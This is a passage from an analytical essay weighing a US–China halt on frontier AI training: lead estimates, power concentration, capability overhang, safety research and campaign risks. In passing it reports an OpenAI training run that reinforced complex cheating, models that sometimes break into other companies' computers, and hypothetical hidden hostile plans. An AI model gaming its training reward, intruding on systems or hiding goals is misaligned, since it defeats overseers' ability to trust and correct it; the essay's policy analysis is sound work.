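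The United States is ahead, but estimates of its lead vary. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year (ChinaTechNews, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October. But Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

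These estimates may not conflict, because some measure performance and another measures time. A 3% gap equals three months of progress if the best scores rise by 1% a month, but nine months if they rise by a third of a percent a month.

If only American labs stopped and China continued at its present pace, China would close a nine-month gap in nine months and be three years ahead after three years and nine months. A short American halt would therefore not lead to the situation Amodei describes, unless AI sped up its own development so much that a far smaller lead became decisive, a possibility that is harder to dismiss than it was a year ago.

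A halt that bound both the United States and China would avoid most of this problem. The Chinese government would have to take part, because no small group of companies could stop development there by agreement. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three leading American developers and dozens of strong Chinese ones.

Carlsmith worries that the leading country could lose its advantage when such a halt ends, even if nobody breaks the agreement. Before a lab could train its next model, inspectors would have to judge whether the model was safe, and they might need the lab's technical secrets to do so. An American lab would expect any Chinese inspectors to pass those secrets on.

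China has shown some interest in managing the risks. The Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described both countries as racing while expressing concerns, and China has agreed to the planned channel for AI incidents. Neither is an offer to stop. Grace argues against assuming that China would refuse, because countries with very different cultures have barely pursued human cloning even without an explicit agreement, and China imprisoned a man who edited the genes of babies. But cloning offers a government much less money and military power than AI does.

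Staying ahead could also provoke an attack. Patell and Guest (2026) warn in *Demonstrating Restraint* that rivals might strike the United States to stop it from gaining an overwhelming advantage through AI, even if AI could not actually provide one. They propose that the United States make credible promises not to threaten other countries' survival. A halt that both sides could verify would also reduce rivals' fear of such an advantage.

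### Who would hold the power?

Carlsmith worries most that a halt could concentrate too much power. A national regulator can approve AI models without owning any, just as aviation officials certify aircraft without building them. Rival states have no neutral body to do this, so the country or coalition that enforced the halt might also end up controlling the only advanced AI, either through a single global project or through military dominance. MIRI's plan for a single monitored project carries this risk.

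One opponent of a pause estimated in 2023 that a successful global pause would carry a 30–40% risk of tyranny, compared with a 1–2% risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI. If that estimate of tyranny is right and permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, even someone who thinks AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone should reject a halt. But the 30–40% figure is a guess with little evidence. Inspectors have monitored nuclear facilities for decades without this leading to a world government, although checking AI research would be more intrusive.

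Unrestrained development could concentrate power as well. Amodei worries that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either companies or governments, and a halt would give people time to create checks on both. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, making it transparent, and adding sunset clauses so that the rules expire unless governments renew them. MIRI's draft treaty has no sunset clause. Bostrom warns that if a halt exempted national security, AI development could move into the armed forces, where there is less public oversight and more risk of a coup.

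The danger depends on how long the halt lasts. Governments would need a level of surveillance that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary" to be sure that nobody was secretly researching better algorithms. He thinks controls on computing power alone could hold for at least a few years. A halt of two or three years might therefore avoid the most oppressive measures, but one lasting several decades probably could not.

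### Capability overhang

During a halt on training, developers could still get better chips and find better algorithms. Once the halt ended, they could use several years of improvements in a single training run. People would then face a much more capable system without having had weaker versions to study.

The size of the jump depends on whether the halt also covers chips. Suppose the halt lasts five years. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, it would quadruple over the five years. Suppose also that better algorithms triple training efficiency each year without a halt but multiply it by only 1.5 with one, as in the earlier example for MIRI's treaty.

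| Five-year policy | Gain from chips | Gain from algorithms | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 4-fold | 243-fold | 972-fold, spread over many models |
| Halt on training only | 4-fold | 7.6-fold | 30-fold, available at once |
| Halt on training and chip production | None | 7.6-fold | 7.6-fold, available at once |

The table leaves out growth in the number of chips, and including it would make a training-only halt look worse. With these figures, AI would still be less capable after five years with a halt than without one, but the danger comes from a sudden jump in capability.

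Governments could reduce that danger by raising the training limit in steps. If they doubled it every six months, developers would need about two and a half years to use up a 30-fold overhang. That would work only while governments stayed in control. If the treaty collapsed, developers could use the whole overhang at once. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which a halt lasts until people can run dangerous models on ordinary consumer hardware and nobody can enforce the halt any longer.

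Stopping chip production would prevent much of this overhang, but it would be harder politically because other industries use many of the same chips. MIRI's draft would restrict research into better AI chips but let factories keep making monitored ones, so part of the overhang would remain.

METR's findings suggest that AI is speeding up its own development. This makes it less certain that AI would advance gradually without a pause, as opponents of one could argue in 2023. Because a sudden jump could happen even without a halt, an overhang is more a reason to design a halt carefully than to avoid one.

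### Would safety research stall?

Opponents of the proposed 2023 pause also said alignment researchers needed better models to test their ideas on. Before GPT-3, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and the opponents thought little of the work from that period. They feared a pause would limit researchers to GPT-4, which they considered fairly well aligned already. They also expected training to remove any secret hostile plans, because these would not help a model score well.

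The first argument has weakened because models have improved so much. If labs halted today, researchers could spend years studying systems that already carry out long research tasks and sometimes break into other companies' computers. Amodei wants extra time with current models for the same reason.

Later evidence has weakened the case for optimism about training. An OpenAI training run reinforced complex cheating, as one would expect when cheating raises the score. This shows that training can make bad behaviour more common, though not that it would also produce a hidden plan to take over.

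A halt's rules would determine how much safety research could continue. Carlsmith wants to allow alignment research, including research done by AI systems, and to give it enough computing power. He favours requiring developers to meet safety standards before each new stage of development, rather than imposing one long stop followed by another race.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, would use a halt to raise human intelligence until people are smart enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith expects the biological versions of this plan to take more than a decade. A halt that long would lead to more deaths, require harsher enforcement and build up a larger overhang than one of two or three years.

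### Could a campaign for a halt backfire?

Bostrom warns that an early pause could seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would help more. A campaign for a halt might do harm even if it failed. Officials may stop listening to campaigners who predict a disaster that does not happen, AI companies may unite against safety researchers, and some campaigners may turn to violence.

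The record so far is mixed. The labs ignored the 2023 open letter and no catastrophe followed, but this evidently did not discredit the idea, since by 2026 several lab leaders were asking for a slower pace themselves. Opponents have also organised, but campaigns for a halt are unlikely to be the only cause, because the donors to Leading the Future, a political fund against AI regulation, oppose much milder rules as well.

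Some safety advocates used to worry that asking for a slowdown would alienate AI researchers. Grace replied that researchers probably don't want to destroy the world either, and that many already consider AI a serious risk. Hubinger's public support for Coxon in September suggests Grace was right about at least some people inside the labs.

Some also fear that officials who do not understand AI would write bad rules. Grace answers that slowing an industry takes little understanding and that governments often do it by accident. That is true, but a clumsy rule could slow medical and safety research as much as dangerous training, or add paperwork without slowing anything dangerous.

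A temporary halt could also become permanent. Bostrom suggests that whoever was in charge might always find a reason to wait a little longer. Grace called the idea that AI research would never restart "wild", but one of her examples of restraint partly supports Bostrom's fear. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while about 500,000 people a year died of it worldwide. Over 30 years that would be 15 million deaths, though nobody knows how many a vaccine would have prevented.

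The conditions for ending a halt therefore matter as much as those for starting one. Carlsmith objects to demanding near-proof that AI is safe, because each year of waiting does harm. By the break-even figures above, continuing the halt would do more harm than good once another year of research would cut the risk by less than about 0.1 percentage points, even if some risk remained.
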